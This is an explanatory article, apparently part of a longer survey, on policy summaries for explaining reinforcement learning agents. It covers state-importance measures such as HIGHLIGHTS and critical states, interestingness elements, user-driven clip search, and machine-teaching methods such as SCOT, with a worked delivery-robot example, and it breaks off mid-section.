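# Policy summaries and abstract policy graphs for explaining reinforcement learning agents

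## Explaining a whole strategy instead of a single action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn it reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent may meet. In most modern agents the policy is a neural network, made up of numerical weights fitted during training, and it covers far more situations than anyone could review one by one. People who have to rely on such an agent need a shorter account of how it behaves, which researchers call a policy summary or strategy summary. It may be a handful of video clips, a small diagram or a few sentences.

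Policy summaries are a small part of explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorted them by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of moves, or one action. At the level of whole policies, 88 works build a readable policy, either from the start or by imitating an opaque one. Another 49 make the description of the agent's environment readable, and only 29 summarise a policy. This imbalance may be why *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still calls the explanation of whole policies "a less mature area".

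### States, actions, rewards and values

Most of this work describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R and a transition function p. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a numerical reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters. For example, if a robot's battery level affects what happens next, it must be part of the state.

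A policy, written π, maps states to actions. It can be deterministic, with one action π(s) for each state, or it can give each action a probability, π(a | s). The agent's aim in training is to find a policy with a high return, meaning the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives on the next step and as 8.1 if it arrives two steps after that. An agent with γ close to 0 gives little weight to rewards after the next one. In tasks that never end, a γ below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite.

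Two further quantities measure how good a situation is for an agent that follows the policy π:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now, even if the policy recommends another action, and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between Q(s, a) and V(s) therefore measures how a single departure from the policy changes the expected return. Many methods for choosing what to include in a summary start from Q-values.

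Agents learn their Q-values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent corrects an old estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Nothing corrects the estimates for states the agent never visits, but a neural network still outputs values for them.

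### An example: the delivery robot

A hypothetical robot delivers parcels around a building. Three yes/no features (battery low, carrying a parcel, floor wet) define its eight possible states, and it can charge, deliver or fetch. It charges when the battery is low. Otherwise, it delivers if it is carrying a parcel and fetches one if it is not. Its Q-values are as follows.

| Battery | Parcel | Charge | Deliver | Fetch | Robot's choice |
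|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Carrying | 6 | −10 | −12 | Charge |
| Low | Empty | 4 | −6 | −8 | Charge |
| Full | Carrying | 7.9 | 8 | −20 | Deliver |
| Full | Empty | 4.2 | 4 | 5 | Fetch |

In each row the robot picks the action with the highest value, but some mistakes would lower the expected return far more than others. With a low battery and a parcel on board, setting off to deliver would lower it from 6 to −10. With a full battery and a parcel, a needless trip to the charger would lower it by 0.1.

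The table has no column for the wet floor because that feature doesn't change any of the numbers. The robot never encountered a wet floor in training, so its four wet-floor states are out-of-distribution. It will charge, deliver and fetch on a wet floor exactly as it does on a dry one, and its Q-values won't show whether that is a mistake.

This strategy fits in four lines that anyone can read. With thirty yes/no features instead of three, there would be more than a billion states, and real agents have richer inputs than that. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, give the example of an autonomous car, whose states combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances, and camera, radar and laser readings. Even an experienced driver has probably never thought about many of these states, such as a nearby car's tyre exploding.

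### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state. Suppose the robot turns towards its charger while carrying a parcel, and a colleague asks why. A good local answer is that the battery is low and that delivering now has an expected return of −10, compared with 6 for charging, but the colleague still doesn't know what the robot would do with a full battery.

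A global explanation describes how the agent behaves across states. In a survey chapter, Amitai and Amir identify three main types: readable representations of the policy or its MDP, demonstrations of the policy in action, and rule-based methods. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne compare global and local explanations using a medical example. A local explanation of a treatment policy might give the reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient, while a global summary might show patients in various conditions and the treatment the policy would assign to each. Local explanations usually follow the decision, but a summary is meant to be available before the agent acts, when someone can still choose a different agent or keep this one away from certain tasks.

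Several earlier systems let users ask a robot what it would do in a given state, or why it did something. Amir and colleagues object that piecing together a whole strategy from such answers leaves the hardest part to the user, who has to know which situations to ask about and put in a lot of work asking. Someone who never thinks of wet floors will never ask the delivery robot about them. Methods for explaining classifiers (programs that sort inputs such as images into categories) also do not transfer directly to agents. Some of them convey a whole model through a varied set of example inputs, but they don't account for rewards or for how one decision changes the next situation, and an agent's strategy consists of such linked decisions.

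Explaining how the agent works inside doesn't help much either. People form mental models of the systems they use, which are working ideas of what a system does and why. According to the older research on human-computer interaction that Amir and colleagues draw on, these models are incomplete and unstable, and people are bad at using them to predict behaviour. People given a description of the learning algorithm would have to make just this kind of prediction, so Amir and colleagues propose showing them the behaviour itself.

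Local and global explanations overlap a little. A policy in the form of a decision tree explains each action as well as the whole strategy, and Saulières classifies such work under policies because the explanation of an action follows from the policy. A summary can also include local explanations, such as saliency maps, which are image overlays that mark what most influenced each decision shown.

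### Why watching the agent is a poor substitute

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give two reasons against learning an agent's strategy by watching it run. Much of what an agent does is uninteresting to a viewer, as when a self-driving car sits in traffic for an hour. Long recordings also take time to watch, so people stop early or lose focus and may miss important moments.

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) tested how many of an agent's decisions matter to its performance, using trained agents in small grid worlds, several Atari video games and CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole. Over many runs, they replaced each agent's decisions in some randomly chosen states with a simple default, usually "repeat the previous action". They then ranked states by how strongly the replacement was associated with failure to reach a target score. When they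 kept the agent's own decisions only in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else, performance stayed similar or dropped slightly, often with the default covering 90% of states. A viewer learns little from watching the agent in the lower-ranked states, although its decisions there aren't necessarily irrelevant, since repeating the last action may be a good choice.

In CartPole, the pole spends most of its time near upright, but the decisions that matter come when it is about to fall. For comparison, Pouget and colleagues tried ranking states by how often the agent visited them, but this did not produce simplified policies that performed well. The result is direct evidence against simply watching an agent to understand its policy, because a viewer also sees states in proportion to how often they occur.

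Language-model agents show a similar skew. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that answers questions by searching the web. They gave it 70 questions, which produced 294 states. At each state, they resampled the agent's action, let it continue in its most likely way, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. The choice of action made almost no difference in more than half of the states, but the standard deviation was above 0.4 in around 10% of them.

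Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, describe this skew using what they call decision density, the expected number of turns that affect the outcome divided by the length of the run. Their example is a coding agent fixing a bug. Deciding whether the fault lies in the parser or the optimizer affects everything the agent does next. Once it has decided to look at the failing tests, it hardly matters whether it runs one test, runs them all or reads a saved log. At an illustrative density of 0.05, someone watching a 200-turn run would see about ten turns that affected the outcome. However, Pernot and Retault were studying how routine turns hinder training, and their measurements come from an artificial environment in which they set the density by hand.

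Both papers vary the action only among those the agent might itself take, so they can miss moments when a wrong move would be harmful. The delivery robot always charges when its battery is low, so resampling its action would never produce a different one, and the state "low and carrying" would score zero. Yet delivering in that state would lower the expected return by 16 points. The papers therefore give good evidence that the variation in an agent's own choices rarely decides the outcome, but dangerous states may be more common than their counts suggest.

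Amir and Amir also tested summaries that resemble watching an agent play from the start until time runs out. In one experiment, 40 participants compared agents playing a Pac-Man game, and some of the summaries showed only the first few clips of an agent's play. These opening clips were most misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between an agent trained for 200 games and a much better one trained for 2,000. Amir and Amir suspect that the better agent took more risks early on, because participants often described its play as risky.

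### Which states, in what form, through what interface

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, framed summarizing an agent's strategy as a research problem, and their 2019 paper developed the idea further. They start from what people need a summary for. Someone may have to choose between agents that do the same job, decide how much autonomy to give one of them, or approve its strategy before it is used. Others will work alongside the agent, as a surgeon does with a surgical robot. No single summary is likely to suit all of these people. Someone choosing between two search-and-rescue robots may learn the most from scenes in which the robots would act differently. An operator worried about one robot's blind spots may learn more from situations where a mistake would make a building collapse.

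The framework splits the task into three parts. The first, state extraction, selects which situations to include in the summary, along with the agent's actions in them. The selection should cover what the user cares about, be short enough to review, and include some context, such as how likely each situation is. Amir and colleagues suggest several ways to find these situations. One is to use the agent's own Q-values to spot states where the choice of action matters. Another is to choose the examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the policy. The least familiar is to ask people to program their own agents for the same task. If their programs distinguish between certain situations, the programmers presumably thought the difference mattered, so a summary could concentrate on those situations.

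A summary also needs to represent states in a way people can understand, because an agent may base its decisions on raw sensor readings that mean nothing to a person. For a rescue robot, Amir and colleagues imagine working with domain experts to reduce these readings to a map and the likelihood of collapse in each area. Treating many raw states as one also leaves fewer states to choose from when making a summary. Abstract policy graphs, small diagrams whose nodes are groups of states, take this grouping further.

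The third part is the interface. Video suits a car or a household robot, but for an agent that gives investment advice, plots of financial trends with its actions listed beside them may work better. Users should also be able to ask for the riskiest situations or for what the agent would do in a case they describe. Designers also need to find out how people extrapolate from what they see, because the same clips can lead to different predictions. A viewer who sees the delivery robot charge twice with a low battery may conclude that it always charges when low, or that it tends to charge after every delivery.

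These position papers offer much of this as hypotheses. Their most important claim is that people who see well-chosen examples will correctly predict what the agent will do in situations they have not seen.

### Choosing k clips of l steps

Amir and Amir state the extraction problem formally. From recordings of the agent's runs, choose a set of clips

T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩

in which each clip is a sequence of l consecutive states with the actions taken in them:

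⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩

The number k is the summary budget, which limits the time and effort a viewer needs. The summary uses clips instead of single states because an action often makes no sense without context. One second of a self-driving car, for example, shows very little. In the Pac-Man experiments, participants saw five clips of 40 steps each (k = 5, l = 40), or 200 steps of play, which the method under test picked from 50 simulated games. Even a 10,000-step run offers roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to pick five starting points, before ruling out clips that overlap.

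Amir and colleagues give a variant that uses a simulator of the agent to select k single state-action pairs. In another version, the goal is to find the shortest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering all regions of the state space, rather than to fix the length in advance.

A tiny budget can be enough for the delivery robot. Suppose that in one run it fetches a parcel with a full battery, finds the battery low and charges, delivers the parcel, then finds the battery low again and charges. One clip of these four steps (k = 1, l = 4) shows all four rows of the table. Another clip of the same length might show only fetching and delivering on a full battery, so a viewer wouldn't learn that the robot ever charges. Neither clip can include a wet floor if the recordings contain none. Someone with a simulator could put the robot on a wet floor, but only if they thought to test that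 case.

The formal problem does not define what makes one set of clips better than another. Amir and Amir list several possible criteria: how much a different action would have changed the outcome, how varied the clips are, and how often the agent is likely to encounter states like those shown. They based their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, on the first, which they call the importance of a state.

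## State importance: choosing which moments to show

Amir and Amir count a state as important if a wrong action there would greatly reduce the agent's future reward. They measure this as the gap between the best and the worst action, according to the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In a self-driving car, the choice between two city streets gets a low importance score if both lead to a similar arrival time. The choice to leave a motorway scores higher, because missing the exit means a long detour. Saulières traces this idea of importance to work by Clouse in 1996. Researchers used it to choose when an experienced agent should advise a learner before anyone used it for summaries.

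### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The algorithm selects clips while the agent runs in a simulator:

1. At each step, add the current state and action to a rolling record of the last l steps, and calculate the state's importance.
2. If the summary has fewer than k clips, give this state a clip. If the summary is full, do so only when the state is more important than the least important one in it, and drop that one.
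3. Let the simulation run for a few more steps, then save the rolling record as the clip. The viewer will see what led up to the important state and what came after.
4. Consider no new states until a fixed number of steps has passed, so that clips do not overlap.

The summary is stored as a priority queue, a list that always has its least important member ready for removal. Amir and Amir used 40-step Pac-Man clips with a gap of 50 steps. Each clip showed an important state, the 29 steps before it and the 10 steps after it. In the selected states, Pac-Man tended to be close to a ghost or able to eat a power pellet.

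Selecting clips during the simulation saves time and memory, and it could even be done while the agent is still learning. However, the gap can cause the algorithm to miss important states. If a moderately important state enters the summary and a far more important one follows 20 steps later, the algorithm skips the second state, and the clip ends before it appears. An offline version, which Amir and Amir say would be easy to make, could rank all the states before selecting any.

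Another weakness is that the clips will be repetitive if the most important moments all look alike. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of the algorithm, changes the comparison in step 2. It compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary, measured for example by the distance between their lists of features, and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important.

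The delivery robot shows the difference. Its importance scores are 28 when it carries a parcel on a full battery, 18 when it carries one on a low battery, 12 when it is empty on a low battery, and 1 when it is empty on a full battery. Suppose a summary has room for two single states and already contains the two full-battery states, scored 28 and 1. The next time the robot carries a parcel on a full battery, HIGHLIGHTS replaces the 1 with another 28. The viewer then sees two identical deliveries, and no other state can displace them.

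HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new delivery with the old one and leaves the summary unchanged. When the robot is next empty on a low battery, the most similar state in the summary is the empty robot on a full battery, so the new state, which scores 12, replaces the old one, which scores 1. The viewer now sees one delivery and one charge. But the order in which states occur matters. If the robot had first carried a parcel on a low battery, the algorithm would have compared that state's score of 18 with the 28 already in the summary and rejected the state, while keeping the one that scored 1.

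### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot. They call a state critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions over all the others, and they define this in two ways. The first uses the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

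Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a state and highest if all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold t.

This definition fails for many ordinary agents. Training for reward alone can produce a policy that is almost deterministic everywhere, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The agent maximises the expected value of

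Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(·|sₜ))]

where α sets the size of the bonus. Such an agent learns to act randomly where its choice makes little difference, and to act purposefully where a random action would cost more reward than the bonus is worth. Low entropy then indicates that the choice matters.

The second definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

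maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

Here |A| is the number of actions. The left-hand side estimates how much the agent would lose by acting randomly for one step. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable in practice, because quirks of the environment can let a policy raise its entropy. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands, a policy can spread probability over many commands that all turn the car equally far.

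Critical states also tend to resemble one another. For a simulated motorway car, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the most critical 10%, and grouped these into ten clusters using the k-means++ algorithm. They then showed people the most critical state from each cluster. They measured similarity by the output of the neural network's last hidden layer, so two situations that produce similar outputs there may end up in the same cluster even though a person would want to see both.

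Shen and colleagues found the opposite in their language-model agent, whose high-criticality states had clearly higher entropy. The results are compatible because the papers define "critical" differently. Huang and colleagues call a state critical when the agent has a strong preference and most other actions would be worse, whereas Shen and colleagues call it critical when several actions look plausible to the agent but lead to different outcomes. Low-entropy states therefore suit a summary of what an agent has firmly learned, while high-entropy states may be more useful for finding decisions it could get wrong.

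### Where the measures disagree

A third measure based on Q-values subtracts the second-highest value from the highest. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) used it to generate HIGHLIGHTS summaries and credited it to Huber and colleagues (2020). The table applies all of these measures to the delivery robot. The entropy column assumes that the robot picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q, as a maximum-entropy agent with α = 1 would. The highest possible entropy with three actions is 1.10.

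| Battery | Parcel | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Carrying | 18 | 11.3 | 16 | 0.00 |
| Low | Empty | 12 | 7.3 | 10 | 0.00 |
| Full | Carrying | 28 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Full | Empty | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

Carrying a parcel on a full battery ranks first by the HIGHLIGHTS measure and last by another. It tops the first column only because going to fetch a second parcel with the first still on board, which the robot would never do, has a Q-value of −20. The robot's realistic options are to deliver or to charge, and their Q-values differ by 0.1. A one-clip summary would show this near-tie if it used the HIGHLIGHTS measure. Under best-minus-average or best-minus-second, it would show the robot charging with a parcel on board.

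Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure might not make sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent will never consider the worst one. They suggest trying the variance of the Q-values instead, or regret, which is the loss from not taking the best action.

The alternatives also have problems. Best-minus-second gives a state a score of zero if a car can avoid a crash equally well by swerving left or right, even though driving straight on would be a disaster. Best-minus-average depends on how many bad actions the designers included. If the robot had ten more actions as bad as fetching a second parcel, its score in that state would rise from 9.4 to 23.7 with no change in its behaviour. All three measures also need a list of separate actions. Huang and colleagues created one by dividing the car's steering range into 200 values, while *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities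 through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) replaces such scores with a measure of divergence to compare two agents.

Q-values also measure the effect of changing a single action, so importance scores based on them favour the last moment before something happens. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the best-minus-worst measure to a small Pac-Man game and found that Pac-Man was right beside the food in the most important states. Whether Pac-Man eats the food or turns away makes a large difference there, but few players would need advice on that choice. States along the route to the food score lower, presumably because Pac-Man can correct a single wrong turn on the next step. HIGHLIGHTS also shows the 29 steps before each important state, which may include some of this route.

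### Frequency, diversity and interestingness

Important states can be rare, so a summary based on importance may consist of unusual emergencies. Amir and Amir warn that viewers could give such events too much weight. Diversity is a property of the whole summary, since it depends on how the clips differ from each other.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that importance is too narrow a basis for judging what an agent can and cannot do. They record what happens as the agent learns and acts, and look for several kinds of "interesting" moment:

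- Frequent and infrequent situations are the states that the agent visited most and least often.
- Certain and uncertain executions are states where the agent nearly always took the same action, or spread its choices widely. The measure is entropy divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1.
- Minima and maxima are states whose value V(s) is no higher, or no lower, than that of any state observed to follow them.
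- Sequences are likely paths from a minimum to a maximum. A shortest-path algorithm finds the most likely route to each maximum, and the system picks the destination with the highest product of probability and value.

Minima are more common than the name suggests. In the delivery robot's four-step run from the previous section, three of the four states are minima because each leads to a state with a higher value. The only maximum is the state in which the robot carries a parcel on a full battery. A sequence could show the robot starting without a parcel on a low battery, then charging, fetching a parcel and charging again until it is ready to deliver. A viewer would learn more about the robot's strategy from this sequence than from any single moment in it.

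Sequeira and Gervasio also use a different diversity rule from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. When a summary is full and a new clip arrives, they keep the set of k clips that maximizes the product of the largest and smallest distances between any two clips. Each clip has 21 steps and fades in and out around the selected moment, because early viewers could not always tell which part of the action to notice.

They tested these summaries with three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river to reach lilypads. The first agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of time, and it reached level 2.0 on average. The third had received a huge penalty in training for falling into the river, so it never learned to jump onto the logs and never left level 1.

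Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each participant saw six of eleven types of summary, and each summary showed videos of the three agents side by side. Participants believed that the players were human. They rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The table shows how far their view of the agents' relative ability differed from results in 2,000 test games, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

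| Moments in the summary | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

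People who saw only frequent moments judged accurately which agents could reach advanced levels but judged poorly which ones needed help. Infrequent moments had the opposite effect, and a mixture of the two worked well for both questions. The summary with one clip of each kind did badly, even though it had six clips instead of four, and participants were least confident after seeing it. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused them. Half of the clips in that summary showed unusual situations or moments when the agent's choice of action was uncertain. A single sequence did well on both questions and left people the most confident.

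Summaries of moments when the agent was certain also did well in this table, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that showing only good moments misleads people. But participants also had to say where on the screen each agent spent its time and where it needed practice. For the overcautious agent, these summaries left people far from the truth on both questions (0.70 and 0.63), while summaries that mixed frequent and infrequent moments did better (0.30 and 0.04).

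None of the summaries revealed that the third agent's problem was the river. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, people thought it needed practice everywhere. The right answer could not have scored well, because the study measured the need for practice by the number of deaths in each region, and this agent never entered the water. The study also did not include summaries based on Q-value gaps. It gives good reason to mix different kinds of moment, but it doesn't show that interestingness is a better guide than importance.

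The original method relies on counting visits to each state, which was possible because these agents observed only four simple features. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) adapted the approach to neural network agents, whose inputs rarely repeat exactly.

### Relying on the agent's own judgement

The main objection to importance scores is that they come from the same agent the summary should help people judge. Amir and Amir note that a poor agent may not recognise states that people would consider important. They suspect this made the summaries of their two weaker Pac-Man agents less useful. Likewise, no formula based on the delivery robot's Q-values could identify the wet floor as a danger.

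Even a very good agent can misjudge which moments are important. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) compared agents' own importance scores with the effect of disrupting the agents' play. They define the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of discounted reward if random actions replace the agent's next n choices. To estimate it, they save the game at that moment and let the agent play on normally. They then reload the game many times, with different random actions each time, and compare the average reward with that of normal play.

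For n = 1, this quantity equals the one in the second definition of a critical state if the agent always takes its best action and its Q-values are accurate. The simulation therefore tests whether the Q-values are accurate.

Grushin and colleagues ran the test on agents playing two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. The agent's own score was the gap between its best and worst Q-values or, for agents without Q-values, between the highest and lowest log probabilities of its actions. They describe the link between this score and true criticality as noisy and weak. One Pong agent won by almost the maximum margin even though its network appeared to underestimate the importance of some situations, which suggests that an agent can choose good actions without knowing how bad the alternatives are.

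The number of mistakes matters as well. For one Beamrider agent, a single random action had little effect unless the agent's score was above 5, but 16 in a row did noticeable damage at scores as low as 1. A summary that chooses moments by the effect of a single action would tend to omit those where only a series of mistakes does damage.

Simulation is too slow to use while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues use it to calibrate the score that is quicker to compute. For each value of the score, they work out how many random actions the agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a limit set by the user. They call this number the safety margin. For the same Beamrider agent, 47% of lost games fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. The same data could help select clips for a summary, where speed matters less. The method requires a simulator that can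 return to an earlier moment, or at least replay it exactly, and it still measures damage by the reward the designers chose.

Another remedy is to combine importance scores from different agents, as Amir and Amir suggested. Amitai and Amir did something similar to summarize disagreements between two agents. They put both agents' Q-values on a common scale, then added up both agents' values for the state each agent reaches a few steps after they diverge. A disagreement scores highly if both agents assign a high value to one outcome and a low value to the other. It scores low if the agents' cars overtake on different sides but end up in the same place, even if each agent gave the other's action a much lower Q-value than its own. This guards against one agent's errors, but not against errors that both share.

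### Selection rules from 2025

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) score whole runs instead of single states. For each state, they multiply the gap between the values of the best and worst actions by a second factor, then average the results over the run. Closeness to the goal worked best of the factors they tried. They estimated it by comparing the state's value with that of the final state.

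Clifford F and colleagues tested the new rule on runs collected throughout training, which included both good and bad attempts. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the older rule chose the five runs with the highest average Q-value gap. These all lasted until the 1,000-step limit and earned an average reward of 117. The five runs chosen by the new rule took 319 steps on average and earned 207. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum, the two rules hardly differed, with averages of 70.0 and 68.8 steps. The researchers then took each rule's top run and forced the agent to take a different action at each state in turn. In Acrobot, every alternative to the new rule's choice was longer, while some alternatives to the older rule's choice were shorter.

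These results show that the new rule is better at finding successful runs, but not that it gives people an accurate picture of an agent. A summary of only successes would hide what the agent does when it fails. The rule also uses the agent's own values twice, and no people took part in the tests. Clifford F and colleagues add that the rule offers less insight into a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly identical in quality.

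Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, object to any fixed rule because it reflects the designer's view of what matters and gives the viewer no control. Their system lets users describe the clips they want by choosing conditions from menus for the start, the end and the steps in between. It translates the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded clips for matches. The version for a simulated motorway allows 30,000 queries. In Frogger, the researchers noticed that an agent sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason, and a user could ask for every clip in which it did so with a clear road ahead. Users still have to know what to ask about, but they can find moments that a rule based on Q-value gaps could easily miss, since a needless step back may reduce the agent's expected return very little.

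## Summaries as lessons: choosing examples that teach the agent's objective

Machine teaching selects clips based on what a viewer will conclude from them, which importance scores don't take into account. The teacher already has a model and looks for examples that would lead a particular learner to it, whereas in ordinary machine learning a program derives the model from examples it receives. For a policy summary, the teacher is a program with full access to the agent's policy, and the learner is the person who watches the summary.

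Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as follows:

maximize ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) over summaries T with |T| = k

Here T is a set of k states, each paired with the agent's action in that state, and π* is the agent's policy. M is a model of how the viewer generalizes, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that this viewer would expect the agent to follow after seeing T. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are, for example by the share of unseen states in which both give the same action.

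The method therefore needs a correct M. In *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, as in the work it builds on, the teacher knows both the target reward function and how the learner learns. That is reasonable when the learner is a program, but researchers have to guess how people learn, and they have mostly used two models. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the viewer infers the agent's reward function from its behaviour and uses it to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. In imitation learning (IL), the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states, without inferring its goals. Suppose the viewer sees the delivery robot charge when its battery is low. An IRL viewer may conclude that the robot is penalised for running flat and expect it to avoid long trips on a half-full battery too, whereas an IL viewer learns only what the robot does when its battery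 is low.

### What one choice reveals about a reward

Research on IRL usually assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The features φ(s) describe what matters in a state, and the weights w say how much each one counts. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Then Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a). If an agent that always acts optimally chooses a when it could have chosen b, an observer can infer that

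w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

A second delivery robot earns a reward for each delivery and receives a penalty each time it is stranded with a flat battery away from its charger. Only the ratio of the penalty to the reward affects its decisions, so we can set the reward to 1 and call the penalty c. When its battery is low, this robot charges before it sets off. Charging first leads to an expected 3 deliveries and no strandings, while leaving at once leads to an expected 4 deliveries and 0.5 strandings. Charging first is at least as good as leaving at once only if 3 ≥ 4 − 0.5c, so the penalty for a stranding must be at least twice the reward for a delivery.

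Another clip shows the robot with a full battery and a long route ahead. It delivers, with expected totals of 4 deliveries and 0.1 strandings, although charging first would have given 3 deliveries and no strandings. If c is the penalty for a stranding, measured in deliveries, this choice implies that 4 − 0.1c ≥ 3, so c is at most 10. A third clip, in which the robot charges instead of accepting 4 deliveries and 1 stranding, would show only that c is at least 1, which the first clip already implies.

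*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) uses such limits to choose examples. A policy's behavioural equivalence class is the set of all reward functions under which it is optimal. If the first two clips contain the only limits that matter in this robot's building, the class is every c from 2 to 10. A viewer who guesses 3 and one who guesses 9 will then predict the same actions, even if the true value is 5, so the summary does not have to reveal the exact reward.

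This works only for the situations used to calculate the limits. Suppose a new route offers (4, 0.15) for delivering and (3, 0) for charging. With a true c of 5, the robot delivers, because 4 − 0.75 is more than 3. The viewer who settled on a c of 9 expects it to charge, because 4 − 1.35 is less than 3. If the reward also had a weight for something that none of the clips involve, the clips would not limit that weight.

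Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works in five steps:

1. Calculate the optimal policy and the feature totals μ(s, a) for every action in every state.
2. Turn each comparison between a chosen action and an alternative into a limit on the weights.
3. Use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to discard limits that the others imply.
4. Run the policy from every possible starting state, and record which of the remaining limits each run reveals.
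5. Add the run that reveals the most missing limits to the summary, and repeat until none are missing.

For the second robot, step 3 discards the limit from the third clip, and step 5 picks the other two clips, or a single run that contains both decisions. Finding the smallest set of runs is computationally hard, so SCOT approximates it. Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT always terminates, and that for several standard IRL algorithms it comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of the best solution, provided the demonstrations contain no errors.

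An older method by Cakmak and Lopes estimates how much of the space of possible rewards each example would rule out. It samples random reward functions and counts how many are consistent with the example. If the agent has two equally good actions in a state and the summary shows both, the region of remaining rewards becomes infinitely thin. The estimate then drops to zero and the method stops, even if much about the reward is still unknown.

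Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features. With ten million samples, the older method took almost three hours per grid on average and chose 8 state-action pairs. A simulated learner taught with those pairs picked wrong actions in 19% of states. SCOT took about one second and chose 17 pairs, and the learner picked wrong actions in 0.7% of states.

A learner can infer more from examples if it knows that someone chose them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people perform a task differently when teaching it, and that standard IRL algorithms learn better from these performances. Brown and Niekum then built a learner that looks for a reward under which the examples would be both optimal and a good choice for teaching. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned from SCOT's examples more efficiently than a learner that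 considered only whether they were optimal. But this reasoning can mislead a viewer when the examples leave something out, because the viewer may assume the omission was deliberate.

### Viewers who reason approximately

SCOT's ideal learner rejects a reward function if the behaviour shown is even slightly worse than the best behaviour under it. In work that preceded the critical-states paper, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, doubted that people can do this. They treat the viewer as a Bayesian, who starts with a probability P(θ) for each possible set of reward weights θ and updates it after watching the robot follow paths ξ₁ to ξₙ:

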